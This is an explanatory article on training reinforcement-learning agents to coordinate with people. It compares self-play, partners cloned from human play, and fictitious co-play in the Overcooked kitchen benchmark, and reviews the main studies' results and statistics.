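# Training AI Partners for People With and Without Human Data

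## Why agents that play well together can fail with people

Human-AI coordination is the area of machine learning that studies how artificial agents can work with people on a shared task. Researchers usually build these agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) to collect more reward. A cooperative task needs a second player. Training can take millions or even billions of steps, far too many for a person to play, so the second player is nearly always simulated, and researchers have to decide how it behaves.

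The simplest choice is self-play, in which the agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play needs no human players and supplies as much practice as the computer can simulate. It produced some of the best-known programs for chess, Go and poker. But it works poorly when the other player is a teammate, because cooperative and competitive games have different reward structures.

### Competition and cooperation

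In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Write V(π, μ) for the agent's expected score when it follows policy π and the other player follows μ. Suppose self-play has reached an equilibrium (π\*, μ\*), a pair of policies from which neither player can profit by departing alone. The opponent is then already holding the agent's score as low as anyone can against π\*. So for any other opponent μ,

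V(π\*, μ) ≥ V(π\*, μ\*).

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that learns an equilibrium strategy through self-play will, on average, score at least as well against a stranger as it did in training, and the stranger's mistakes can only raise its score. This is because every equilibrium strategy in these games is also a maxmin strategy, one with the best possible worst case. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) traces this result to John von Neumann's work of 1928.

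The inequality reverses in a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same reward. The partner at equilibrium is already helping as much as any partner can, given π\*, so every other partner gives V(π\*, μ) ≤ V(π\*, μ\*). An agent's score with a copy of itself is therefore the highest it can get with any partner, and its score with a stranger will often be lower.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small decision trees to contrast competition with cooperation. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the right-hand branch, where it can count on 3 points against a perfect opponent. The human errs, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent heads for the branch that holds 8 points, assuming its partner will also choose well. The human errs again, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the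 tree.

The guarantee for zero-sum games covers the equilibrium, but a self-play run may not reach it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a single network trained without averaging can circle an equilibrium indefinitely, while the average of its policies over time converges. The guarantee also doesn't extend in general to games with three or more players, although self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker without it. Better algorithms and more computing power do help in these competitive games, but they may not help with cooperation. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) observes that even infinite computing power would not make self-play reliable with people. Its clearest example is that agents inventing a language from scratch will almost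 certainly not invent English.

### Conventions

As the language example shows, cooperation can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Two friends want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants. They like both equally and cannot contact each other beforehand, so each can choose sensibly and still end up eating alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses this case to introduce the philosopher David Lewis's account of convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another solution would have worked as well, and self-perpetuating because nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

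Lewis also required that everyone know of the convention and know that everyone else knows. Machine-learning researchers tend to use a less demanding definition. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game. Two conventions are incompatible if players drawn from each do not form an equilibrium together. In the paper's traffic simulation, ten agents had to cross a grid to reach their goals, and separate training runs settled on opposite sides of the road. Agents did well with their training partners and worse with agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

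*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. The reward favours neither side, so chance determines which one each training run settles on. When robots from independent runs are put together, a test known as cross-play, they crash half the time. The same mixing does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, because optimal policies are interchangeable. Some conventions are much harder to guess than which way to swerve, such as the private meanings that agents have attached to colour hints in the card game Hanabi.

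A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner. An agent that has converged in self-play is a best response to its own copy, so its failure with people doesn't mean that self-play optimises badly. Self-play optimised the agent for a partner it no longer has when it plays with people.

### The objective both camps share

If researchers could predict exactly what a person would do in every situation, most of the difficulty would disappear. As Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, the agent would only need to learn a best response to the predicted actions. Once a partner's policy is fixed, the partner is mathematically part of the environment, because the probability of moving from one state to the next already includes the partner's likely actions. Ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning then applies.

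People are not all alike, however, so a single fixed partner will not do. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, describe each person by a hidden variable that stands for style, skill, reaction speed and so on, and treat the human population as a distribution over that variable. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write the objective directly over partner policies. In the notation used above, both come to

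choose π to maximise E[V(π, μ)], with the partner μ drawn from a distribution D.

Here E is the average over partners, weighted by how common each one is. The agent is not told in advance which partner it has. If its policy can use what has happened so far, the agent may do better by spending the first few moments finding out, and agents can learn to adapt this way without anyone programming them to.

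The two camps roughly agree on this formula but disagree about where D should come from. Human-free training builds D from artificial agents. Researchers assemble a partner population, a set of policies that might differ in their random starting points or level of skill, and train one agent to do well across the set. They don't use recorded human play in training, though people may still test the resulting agent.

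Human-anchored training fits D to recordings of people. The usual tool is behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning: a model receives the situations that recorded players faced and learns to assign high probability to the actions they took. The clone then serves as a training partner. Note that the agent does not imitate the clone. It learns by reinforcement to play well with it, which may call for quite different actions. (Recorded play can also restrain the agent's own policy, so that it does not drift too far from human habits.)

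Models of human play are also used to test agents. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often try out agents first with a human proxy, a model fitted to human play that takes the place of a real partner. Carroll and colleagues fitted their proxy to recordings held back from training, so that no agent trained with human data had trained with the proxy itself. A good score with a proxy is still weaker evidence than a good score with people. Theirs, for example, could not learn during a game, unlike real players.

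Papers on both sides describe their goal as zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the term, used it more narrowly, for cases where the partner was also trained by a method designed for coordinating with strangers. In their example, two players choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If the players have no shared labels for the levers, two players who each aim for a 1-point lever will match one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. Players who both work this out will pull the 0.9-point lever and score 0.9.

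In the same game, D could instead be a population of self-play agents. These agents always settle on one of the 1-point levers, so, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, a best response to them picks among those nine at random and never picks the tenth. Work on human partners generally uses the broad meaning of the term, since people have not been optimised for anything of the sort.

### An illustration: which way round the kitchen?

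Suppose two cooks share a kitchen built as a loop, just wide enough for one person. If both walk clockwise, or both anticlockwise, they score 200 points in a session. If they walk in opposite directions, they keep blocking each other and score 40. These scores are invented.

One agent always walks clockwise. An adaptive agent waits to see which way its partner sets off and then follows. Waiting lowers its score by 20 points, so it scores 180 with any partner who consistently goes one way.

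If half of all partners walk each way, the fixed agent averages 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 40 = 120, well below the adaptive agent's 180. If 90% of partners walk clockwise, an agent fixed on clockwise averages 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 40 = 184, slightly more than the adaptive agent, while an agent fixed on anticlockwise averages 56.

| Agent | Partners split 50/50 | 90% of partners clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | 120 | 184 |
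| Always anticlockwise | 120 | 56 |
| Adaptive | 180 | 180 |

Self-play would not find the adaptive agent, because a fixed agent scores the full 200 with its own copy and an agent that pauses to look cannot beat that. Self-play is equally likely to settle on either direction, so its expected score with strangers, averaged over both directions, is 120 whatever the strangers' habits.

A partner population that contains both directions would be enough to teach adaptation here, with no human data. On these numbers, recordings of people would add very little, because the fixed clockwise agent overtakes the adaptive one only when more than 87.5% of partners walk clockwise, and at 90% it leads by 4 points. But this depends heavily on how many points the adaptive agent loses while watching its partner. If it lost 60 points rather than 20, the threshold would fall to 62.5%, and the fixed agent's lead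 at 90% would be 44 points. Knowing people's habits helps most when most people share the same habit and an agent would be slow to discover it during play.

Either source of partners can also mislead a designer. Recordings from an unrepresentative group might suggest the wrong direction, which would lead to the 56. An artificial population might omit something that people do. For example, some cooks might prefer to stand still and pass ingredients across the counter instead of circling. An agent trained only with partners who circle has had no practice with such cooks, and the 180 points in the table don't measure how it would cope with them.

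### Overcooked

Most of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built for this research. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination. Two players move around a small kitchen grid. They put three ingredients into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step, a player can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Interacting can mean taking an onion from a dispenser, setting it on a counter or filling a dish, depending on what the player faces and holds.

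Players can carry only one item at a time, so a soup takes at least nine interactions, two for each of the three ingredients and three for the dish. The pair can divide these interactions in many ways.

Five kitchens remain the standard set. The descriptions here combine those from Carroll and colleagues and from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021).

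| Layout | The kitchen | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One tight shared space | Moving without blocking each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one player in each; one room has the serving point close by, the other has the ingredients next to the pots | Dividing the work so that each player does what their room makes easy |
| Coordination Ring | A loop with two equally good directions | Agreeing on clockwise or anticlockwise |
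| Forced Coordination | Two rooms; one player can only hand over ingredients and dishes, the other can only cook and serve | A joint routine, since neither can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a counter | Noticing that passing ingredients across the counter beats carrying them round |

The problem in the invented kitchen actually occurred in Coordination Ring. Carroll and colleagues noticed that self-play agents there usually expected movement in one direction for any given part of the job, while people had no such preference. The agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way.

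Asymmetric Advantages produces a subtler failure. In one scene, a human stands near a finished soup and a stack of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The most efficient plan is for the human to add the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but the human naturally goes for a dish. An agent that assumes an optimal partner expects the human to add the onion, so it also goes for a dish and nobody adds the onion.

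Comparing scores across studies takes some care, because sessions vary in length and some papers report points while others report deliveries. In games with people, Carroll and colleagues used 400 time steps, Strouse and colleagues used 300, and Zhang and colleagues used 200.

### The dispute

Carroll and colleagues, at UC Berkeley, hypothesised that agents would cooperate much better with people if their training included human data or models of people. Strouse and colleagues, at DeepMind, replied that agents mainly need a diverse set of training partners, and that artificial partners can provide this diversity without the expense and possible privacy problems of recording human play. Liang and colleagues see a weakness in each approach, since human data is expensive and artificial partners may not cover what people actually do.

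## 2019: the first evidence that a model of people helps

In January 2019, Lerer and Peysakhovich presented observationally augmented self-play, a way to steer self-play towards the convention of a particular group. The method requires a simulator of the task and a few observations of the group, each recording a situation and the action a member took in it. The agent still learns through self-play, but training also pushes it to act as the group did in the observed situations. This takes far fewer observations than learning the whole task by imitation.

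### How a few observations select a convention

The method relies on the group having already settled into an equilibrium. A task has far more possible policies than equilibria, so a few observations can rule out every equilibrium but one, even if they leave most of the group's behaviour unknown. For example, if the only equilibria are driving on the left and driving on the right, seeing a few cars is enough to tell which one the group follows.

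In principle, the designers could work out every equilibrium and choose the one that makes the observations most probable. That is impractical in all but simple games, so Lerer and Peysakhovich put the observations into the training objective instead. Training adjusts each player's policy πᵢ to increase

V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s).

The first term is the player's expected score given the other players' policies, π₋ᵢ. The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning. It sums over the observed pairs of situation s and action a for that player, and grows as the policy gives those actions higher probability. The weight λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much the observations count.

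A few observations of a group's convention can be enough because self-play reaches different conventions from different starting points. The starting policies that lead to a given convention form its basin of attraction, and observations of the convention can enlarge that basin. In a simple game from the paper, five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who made the same choice. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. If two players start on A and three on B, and players switch only when they would gain by it, everyone ends up on B, because each A player matches one other player but would match three by switching. If the designers have seen one of those B players choose A in the real group, they can start that player on A. Three players are then on A and two on B, so everyone ends up on A.

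The observation should only influence where learning starts. If it permanently fixed that player's choice, it would create a new equilibrium that belongs to neither convention, with this player on A and the other four on B. Designers can avoid this by gradually reducing λ to zero during training, although a constant λ seemed to cause no problems in the experiments.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a general result for two-player games in which a player has more reason to follow a convention as their partner moves closer to it. If learning in such a game always converges, starting from the observed actions never shrinks the set of initial policies from which learning reaches the convention, and at least one possible observation enlarges that set. The follow-up *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) adds that starting self-play from a model fitted to the observations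 can only improve the chance of learning the desired convention.

In the traffic simulation, two observations of each of the ten drivers were enough for a new agent to learn to drive on the group's side of the road. Cloning alone could not produce a competent driver from those 20 observations. The second test was a language game in which a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give the landmarks different symbols, so agents from separate training runs almost never understood each other. Cloning worked for the speaker, which only had to learn three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, which also had to move to the right place, but the combined method succeeded with relatively few observations.

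In the third test, a version of the Stag Hunt, two agents on a grid could gather plants for 1 point each or catch a stag for 5 points each, but they caught the stag only if both stepped on it at the same moment. Early in training, neither agent hunted well, so going after the stag rarely earned points, and ordinary self-play always settled on gathering plants, the worse convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich used different rewards to train a group of agents to hunt, then restored the original rewards and gave a new agent observations of the hunters. With a moderate number of observations, the new agent often learned to hunt, and it then scored more than agents that had trained together from the start.

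All of these groups consisted of artificial agents that had finished training, so they fitted the equilibrium assumption by design, but people may not fit it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) caution that such methods make strong assumptions about human play, which may not hold in more complex settings.

### Building a cloned partner

Carroll and colleagues allowed for people who make mistakes and never reach an equilibrium. They used recorded play only to build models of people.

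The recordings came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who played the five Overcooked kitchens in pairs. After discarding incomplete and very low-scoring games, the researchers had 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. They randomly split each kitchen's games into two groups and fitted a separate model to each group. They used one model, the clone, as the agent's training partner and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing.

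With only one model, an agent could have scored well by exploiting that model's quirks. Using two makes this harder but still possible, because both models came from the same method and the same pool of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. They also chose the two models by hand from five training runs each, looking for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone. They reasoned that real players would probably outscore an imitation of themselves.

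Each model had only about six to nine games to learn from, so the researchers summarised every situation in 64 hand-chosen numbers. Some gave the positions, relative to the player, of the partner, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving point and pots at each stage of filling. Others recorded the player's own position and direction, and whether an empty counter was next to them. A model that learns what people do when the nearest onion is two squares to the left can apply this anywhere in the kitchen. The agents trained by reinforcement learning had millions of steps of practice and received the full grid. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) later addressed the scarcity of data by starting their human models from optimal behaviour, reasoning that people generally act closer to optimally than at random. They found that the models then needed far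 less human data.

The clones tended to get stuck, for example when two of them repeatedly walked into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. As far as they could tell, the rule had little other effect on the clones' behaviour.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that the problem came from the recordings. The player did nothing in 58% of the recorded steps, perhaps because the game moved too fast for people to react, and clones trained on these recordings stand in one place most of the time. Such a clone would often trigger the rule, so some of its movement would be random rather than human.

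### From self-play to the clone

The researchers made the clone part of the simulated kitchen and trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In most kitchens, training with the clone from the start worked badly. A competent clone could earn points on its own, and the agent never learned to do its share.

The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the clone. In Cramped Room, this change ran linearly from 500,000 to 3 million time steps, so at 1.75 million the agent was playing with its copy about half the time. Forced Coordination didn't need the gradual change, because neither player can earn anything there unless both work. In every kitchen, the researchers also gave the agents small bonuses for useful actions, such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced these bonuses to zero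 as training went on.

### Results with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues compared several agents by pairing each with the human proxy in games of 400 time steps. They averaged the results of 100 games for each of five training runs.

| Agent | How it learned |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Played with its own copy |
| Population-based training | Played in a group of three agents, where altered copies of the best agent regularly took the place of the worst |
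| Clone | Imitated recorded players |
| Cloned-partner | Played with the clone, usually after starting in self-play |
| Gold standard | Played with the human proxy itself |

The gold-standard agent shows roughly what a well-prepared partner could achieve with the proxy. Without it, a low score for self-play might only mean that the proxy played too poorly for any partner to help. The self-play and population-based agents did very well with partners like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone and scored well below the gold standard. The cloned-partner agent beat them both and came closer to the gold standard. The remaining gap reflects the differences between the clone that agent trained with and the proxy it was tested with.

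In one position in the Asymmetric Advantages layout, a team of one agent and the human proxy outscored a team of two agents. Carroll and colleagues take this as a sign that the proxy's role there is hard to learn by reinforcement.

They also tested agents that plan their moves by search instead of learning them. The search needed so much computation that they could run it in only two kitchens. One planner worked out a near-optimal plan for both players, made the first move and then planned again. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored higher than the self-play agents did with their copies, but its score fell sharply with the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to come from planning for a partner that moves optimally, when human play is far slower. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did much better.

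However, the planner failed when it was given the clone as its model of the proxy. The pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. The researchers had made all the players deterministic to keep the calculations manageable, so no randomness could break the loop. An approximate model of people therefore helped in reinforcement learning, but only the exact model helped in planning.

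### Results with people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent, trained by self-play, population-based training or cloned-partner training. The cloned-partner agent did better than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

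An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the ordinary variation within them, showed a significant effect of agent type, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. The cloned-partner agent scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01). In some cases, people paired with it outscored pairs of people. Carroll and colleagues infer that the agent would also have beaten the clone in those cases, since an imitator rarely does better than the players it copies, but they did not test the clone with people.

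These figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person seemed more interested in testing the agent, for example by getting in its way, than in making soup. When the researchers included all the games, the lead over population-based training remained significant, but the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The overall test gave F(2,250) = 4.10, which corresponds to p ≈ .02, although the paper reports p < .01.

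Excluding people who weren't trying seems reasonable, but the researchers had to judge this by looking through the games, and a person who has given up on a frustrating partner can look much like one who never tried. The exclusions do not obviously favour any agent, as there were 15 each for population-based and cloned-partner training and 11 for self-play. The analysis also appears to treat each game as a separate observation. One person's five games are probably related, so the p-values may be too small.

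### Why the lead was smaller with people

The cloned-partner agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is mainly because people learn. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup to the serving point by the same route, even when its partner was in the way. Unlike the proxy, people could notice this and keep clear. Human adaptation therefore helped the self-play agents most, because they had the most awkward habits to work around. The cloned-partner agent could make little use of that adaptation because it had trained with a clone that never adapted.

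The quality of the clone also varied between kitchens. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the human models scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where good play depends on passing items across a counter. The researchers blame the poor clone for the agent's weaker results in those two kitchens. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was good but reinforcement learning went badly, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

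Even so, the clone predicted people's actions much better than the self-play agents did. Carroll and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the actions people chose in the user study's games. The clone and the proxy did reasonably well, while the self-play and population-based agents did poorly. Those agents so often put nearly all their probability on an action the person didn't choose that the researchers had to set a minimum probability of 0.001 to keep the calculation from breaking down.

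The results with the proxy and with people are not fully comparable. After the user study, the researchers improved their training settings and updated the simulations, but they did not repeat the study with people, so the simulation results come from better-tuned agents.

### Human data or just noise?

The cloned-partner agent was more flexible than the self-play agents. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and would wait for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. The cloned-partner agent used either pot as needed. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when taking a dish to a finished soup, but usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

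An agent might learn this flexibility from a partner that behaves like a person, but Carroll and colleagues also raised the possibility that any sufficiently unpredictable partner would do. Two self-play agents that have found an efficient routine keep returning to the same few situations. A clone acts more randomly, so it leads the agent into situations that the routine would never produce. The agent could then do better with people because fewer situations are new to it, whether or not the clone behaves like a person.

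The researchers thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, yet agents trained this way had the same trouble with people. A planner can calculate a move from any situation, even an unfamiliar one, but the planners showed broadly the same pattern as the learned agents.

The first reason is fairly weak. The population had only three agents, which trained together, and Knott and colleagues note that such populations tend to converge on very specific equilibria in cooperative games. These agents may therefore not have encountered many more situations than ordinary self-play agents did.

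The planners provide better evidence. Unfamiliar situations cannot explain why their scores fell, so their results show that wrong expectations about a partner can lower scores on their own. But the results don't show that the clone helped by correcting those expectations, because the planner that used the clone also did badly. The study did not include the agent needed to separate the two explanations, one trained with a partner that was as erratic as the clone but built without human data.

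Knott and colleagues also report that irrelevant dishes left on the counters can disrupt trained agents, including those from the 2019 study, which suggests that the agents had practised in too narrow a range of situations. Later tests of this explanation gave mixed results. When Knott and colleagues started training games from situations in recorded human play, their agents passed more robustness tests but did not score higher on average. *OvercookedV2* (2025), however, attributes most of the failures when separately trained agents play together in the original kitchens to unfamiliar situations.

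What researchers should do next depends on why the clone helps. Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a very simple human model, arguing that if a naive model helps, more sophisticated ones will too. That follows if the clone helps because it resembles people, but if it helps because it is erratic, a more accurate clone might be less erratic and help less.

Carroll and colleagues accepted that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they wanted to try training one agent on many different kitchens. They also proposed adding several human models to a training population, and suggested that the models need not be accurate if together they covered the range of things people might do.

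## 2021: varied artificial partners beat the human model

The 2019 study lacked an agent that had practised with erratic and clumsy partners without using human data. Strouse and colleagues came close to building one. Their method, fictitious co-play (FCP), trains an agent with a large set of self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. In games with people, the FCP agent delivered more soup than one trained with a clone.

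### How fictitious co-play works

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers trained 32 agents by self-play. The runs were independent and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a neural network's starting weights. Each run lasted a billion steps, and the program saved a copy of the agent every 10 million steps. From each run the researchers kept three versions:

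- the untrained agent from the start of the run, which had learned nothing
- a half-trained agent, the version whose score was closest to half the final score
- the fully trained agent from the end of the run

This made a partner population of 32 × 3 = 96. In the second stage, the researchers froze these partners, so that they could no longer learn, and trained a new agent with them. The program drew a partner at random for each game, with equal chances for all. In the notation of the shared objective, the new agent's policy π maximises

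(1/96) Σ V(π, μ), summed over the 96 partners μ.

So the distribution D is one third beginners who cannot play at all, one third mediocre players and one third experts. These proportions are not an estimate of people's skill levels.

Training runs with different seeds can settle on different conventions, such as which side to pass on when two cooks meet. An agent that has to play with partners from every run therefore does better if it watches what its partner does.

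The saved versions differ in skill. A fully trained partner does its share of the work, while an untrained one does almost nothing useful and often gets in the way, so the agent must do most of the cooking wherever the kitchen allows it. Keeping the earlier versions requires no extra training, because every run passes through these stages.

Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent can adapt. Strouse and colleagues compared this with population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs. When these agents share the same reward, they tend to converge on the same way of playing, and the population loses much of its variety. The researchers also gave all their reinforcement-learning agents a memory of the game so far, so that each could respond to how its partner had been behaving.

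FCP is named after fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which agents train against past versions of their opponents. In those games, the past versions keep agents from cycling between strategies, while in FCP they stand in for less skilled teammates.

### The value of unskilled partners

Before recruiting people, Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with artificial partners in games of 540 time steps. One partner was a human proxy, a model fitted to half of their recordings of human play. With this partner, the FCP agent averaged 10.6 deliveries across the five kitchens and outscored the cloned-partner agent, even though the cloned-partner agent had trained with a clone fitted to the other half of the recordings.

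The researchers then removed the untrained and half-trained versions from the population. The new agent now trained with 32 experts that differed only in their random seeds, and its score with the proxy fell to 4.7.

They also varied the partners' networks, building the 32 partners from four kinds, eight of each, with or without memory and with wide or narrow layers. This helped when the partners' earlier versions were left out, but not when they were included (9.9 deliveries with the proxy, against 10.6 without the varied networks).

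| Test partner | Full FCP | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The scores with untrained agents are the least surprising, since the full FCP agent had practised with partners of this kind. The same applies to a lesser degree to the mixed group, because a third of its members were untrained and another third were half-trained. The proxy gives the fairest test, as neither agent had trained with a partner fitted to human data.

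More training runs also helped. With the earlier versions included, the score with the proxy rose from 8.4 deliveries with 4 runs to 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32, but changed little with 64 or 128. Training with even the smallest of these populations, 12 partners from four runs, gave a far higher score than training with 32 experts from 32 runs. In these kitchens, a range of skill seems to have mattered more than a range of conventions.

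A likely reason is that people are slow. Strouse and colleagues found that the people in their study rarely moved. Expert self-play agents hardly ever stand still, so an agent trained only with them gets little practice with a partner who does. Yang and colleagues also judged slowness to be people's main weakness in kitchens this simple, and saw little difference in strategy between people and self-play agents. If that is right, an agent mostly needs to learn to carry on when its partner isn't contributing, and it could learn that from many kinds of unskilled partner.

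The agent may also learn to tell how good its partner is. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent across many kitchens, still using partners from different seeds and in early, middle and late versions. They found that the agent's internal state contained information about its partner's skill. They had also trained the agent to predict what would happen next in the game, which probably contributed.

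The ablation makes it more plausible that the clone in the 2019 study helped only because it was erratic, which Carroll and colleagues had considered but thought unlikely. FCP shows that partners can prepare an agent for people without being modelled on them, but it doesn't show that random behaviour is enough. An untrained partner acts almost at random, while a half-trained one can do part of the job, though badly, rather like a human beginner. The researchers removed both kinds together, so the ablation doesn't show which of them the agent needed.

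### The study with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. After a tutorial and a practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with the order of kitchens and partners randomised. Everyone played with agents from all five training methods: self-play, population play, cloned-partner training, FCP and FCP without the earlier versions. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly.

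This design avoids some of the problems of the 2019 study, in which each person played with only one type of agent. Here each person played with different agents, so the researchers could compare agents using the same person's games, and their analysis accounted for those games being related. Participants also earned 10 cents for every soup, which gave them a reason to cook instead of testing the agent. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 soups, which is between three and four per game. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests match a count of all the games played, so the researchers seem not to have excluded any.

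FCP came out ahead of every other method on both measures.

| FCP compared with | Deliveries | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | t(1707) = 12.3, p < .001 | t(329.6) = 4.9, p < .001 |
| Population play | t(1707) = 8.2, p < .001 | t(399.0) = 2.5, p = .011 |
| Cloned-partner training | t(1707) = 7.8, p < .001 | t(343.1) = 2.0, p = .047 |
| FCP without earlier versions | t(797) = 14.4, p < .001 | t(384.7) = 3.0, p = .003 |

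FCP did at least as well on deliveries as the other methods in each kitchen. Removing the earlier versions reduced deliveries with people, as it had with the proxy. The cloned-partner agent beat self-play (t(1707) = 4.5, p < .001), as it had in 2019, but its deliveries did not differ significantly from those of population play, a fairly simple form of training without human data.

The result for preference is much weaker. Strouse and colleagues describe a strong preference for FCP over all the other agents, but the preference over the cloned-partner agent has p = .047, just below the usual threshold of .05. They describe a correction for multiple comparisons in the analysis of deliveries but not in the analysis of preferences. A strict correction for four comparisons would require p < .0125, which this result would not meet. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes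 preferred other agents to FCP.

People also preferred the cloned-partner agent, which was trained with a human model, to the population-play agent (t(77.8) = 3.1, p = .003), even though the two delivered about the same amount of soup. The study doesn't establish why people preferred it.

### Moving around and sharing pots

Strouse and colleagues studied the recorded games to understand why FCP did better. The FCP agent moved in about 35% of time steps, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where the players are in separate rooms. The researchers interpret this as a sign that it collided with people less often. Movement is an indirect measure, since an agent could move a lot without getting anything done, but some participants' comments support this interpretation. One said that some partners seemed to know they had to go around, while others got stuck until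 the participant moved.

In the kitchens with two pots, the researchers also counted how often each player used each pot. The difference between the two pots' shares of use ranges from 0, for equal use, to 1, for using only one pot. It was 0.14 for people and 0.11 for the FCP agent, which means the FCP agent used one pot about 55.5% of the time. All the other agents strongly favoured a single pot, as the self-play agents had in 2019.

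The cloned-partner agent of Carroll and colleagues had used both pots, but the 2021 version apparently lacked this flexibility. The 2021 comparison may therefore have used a weaker agent than the original.

### How strong was the human-data baseline?

Strouse and colleagues had five recorded two-person games per kitchen, each 1,200 time steps long. They used half of the data for the clone and half for the proxy. The clone therefore learned each kitchen from the equivalent of two and a half games, or about ten minutes of play at the speed used in the later study with people.

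By a calculation that appears in neither paper, the 2021 study had about a third as much human data per kitchen as the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues. The 2021 appendix states that the clones had 12,000 steps per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in 2019, but the two figures count different things. Five games of 1,200 steps come to 6,000 steps of play, so the 12,000 must count each player separately. The 18,000 counts steps of the game, which come to about 36,000 when each player is counted separately. The number of games gives the same ratio, with 5 per kitchen in 2021 and an average of about 15 in 2019.

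Several other things changed between the two studies.

| | Carroll and colleagues | Strouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded games per kitchen | 12 to 17 | 5 |
| Single-player steps available for the clone, per kitchen (calculated) | About 18,000 | About 6,000 |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| What the agent observes | The whole kitchen, as a set of grids | A picture of the 7 × 7 squares around it |
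| Agents | A separate one for each kitchen | One for all five kitchens |
| Games with people | 400 steps in 60 seconds | 300 steps in 60 seconds |

Strouse and colleagues also rebuilt the game in different software and caution that their version was probably not a perfect copy. Most of these changes applied equally to all the agents in their study, so they don't obviously explain why FCP beat the cloned-partner agent. But they mean the study compared FCP with a new version of cloned-partner training, and the original agent might have done better or worse.

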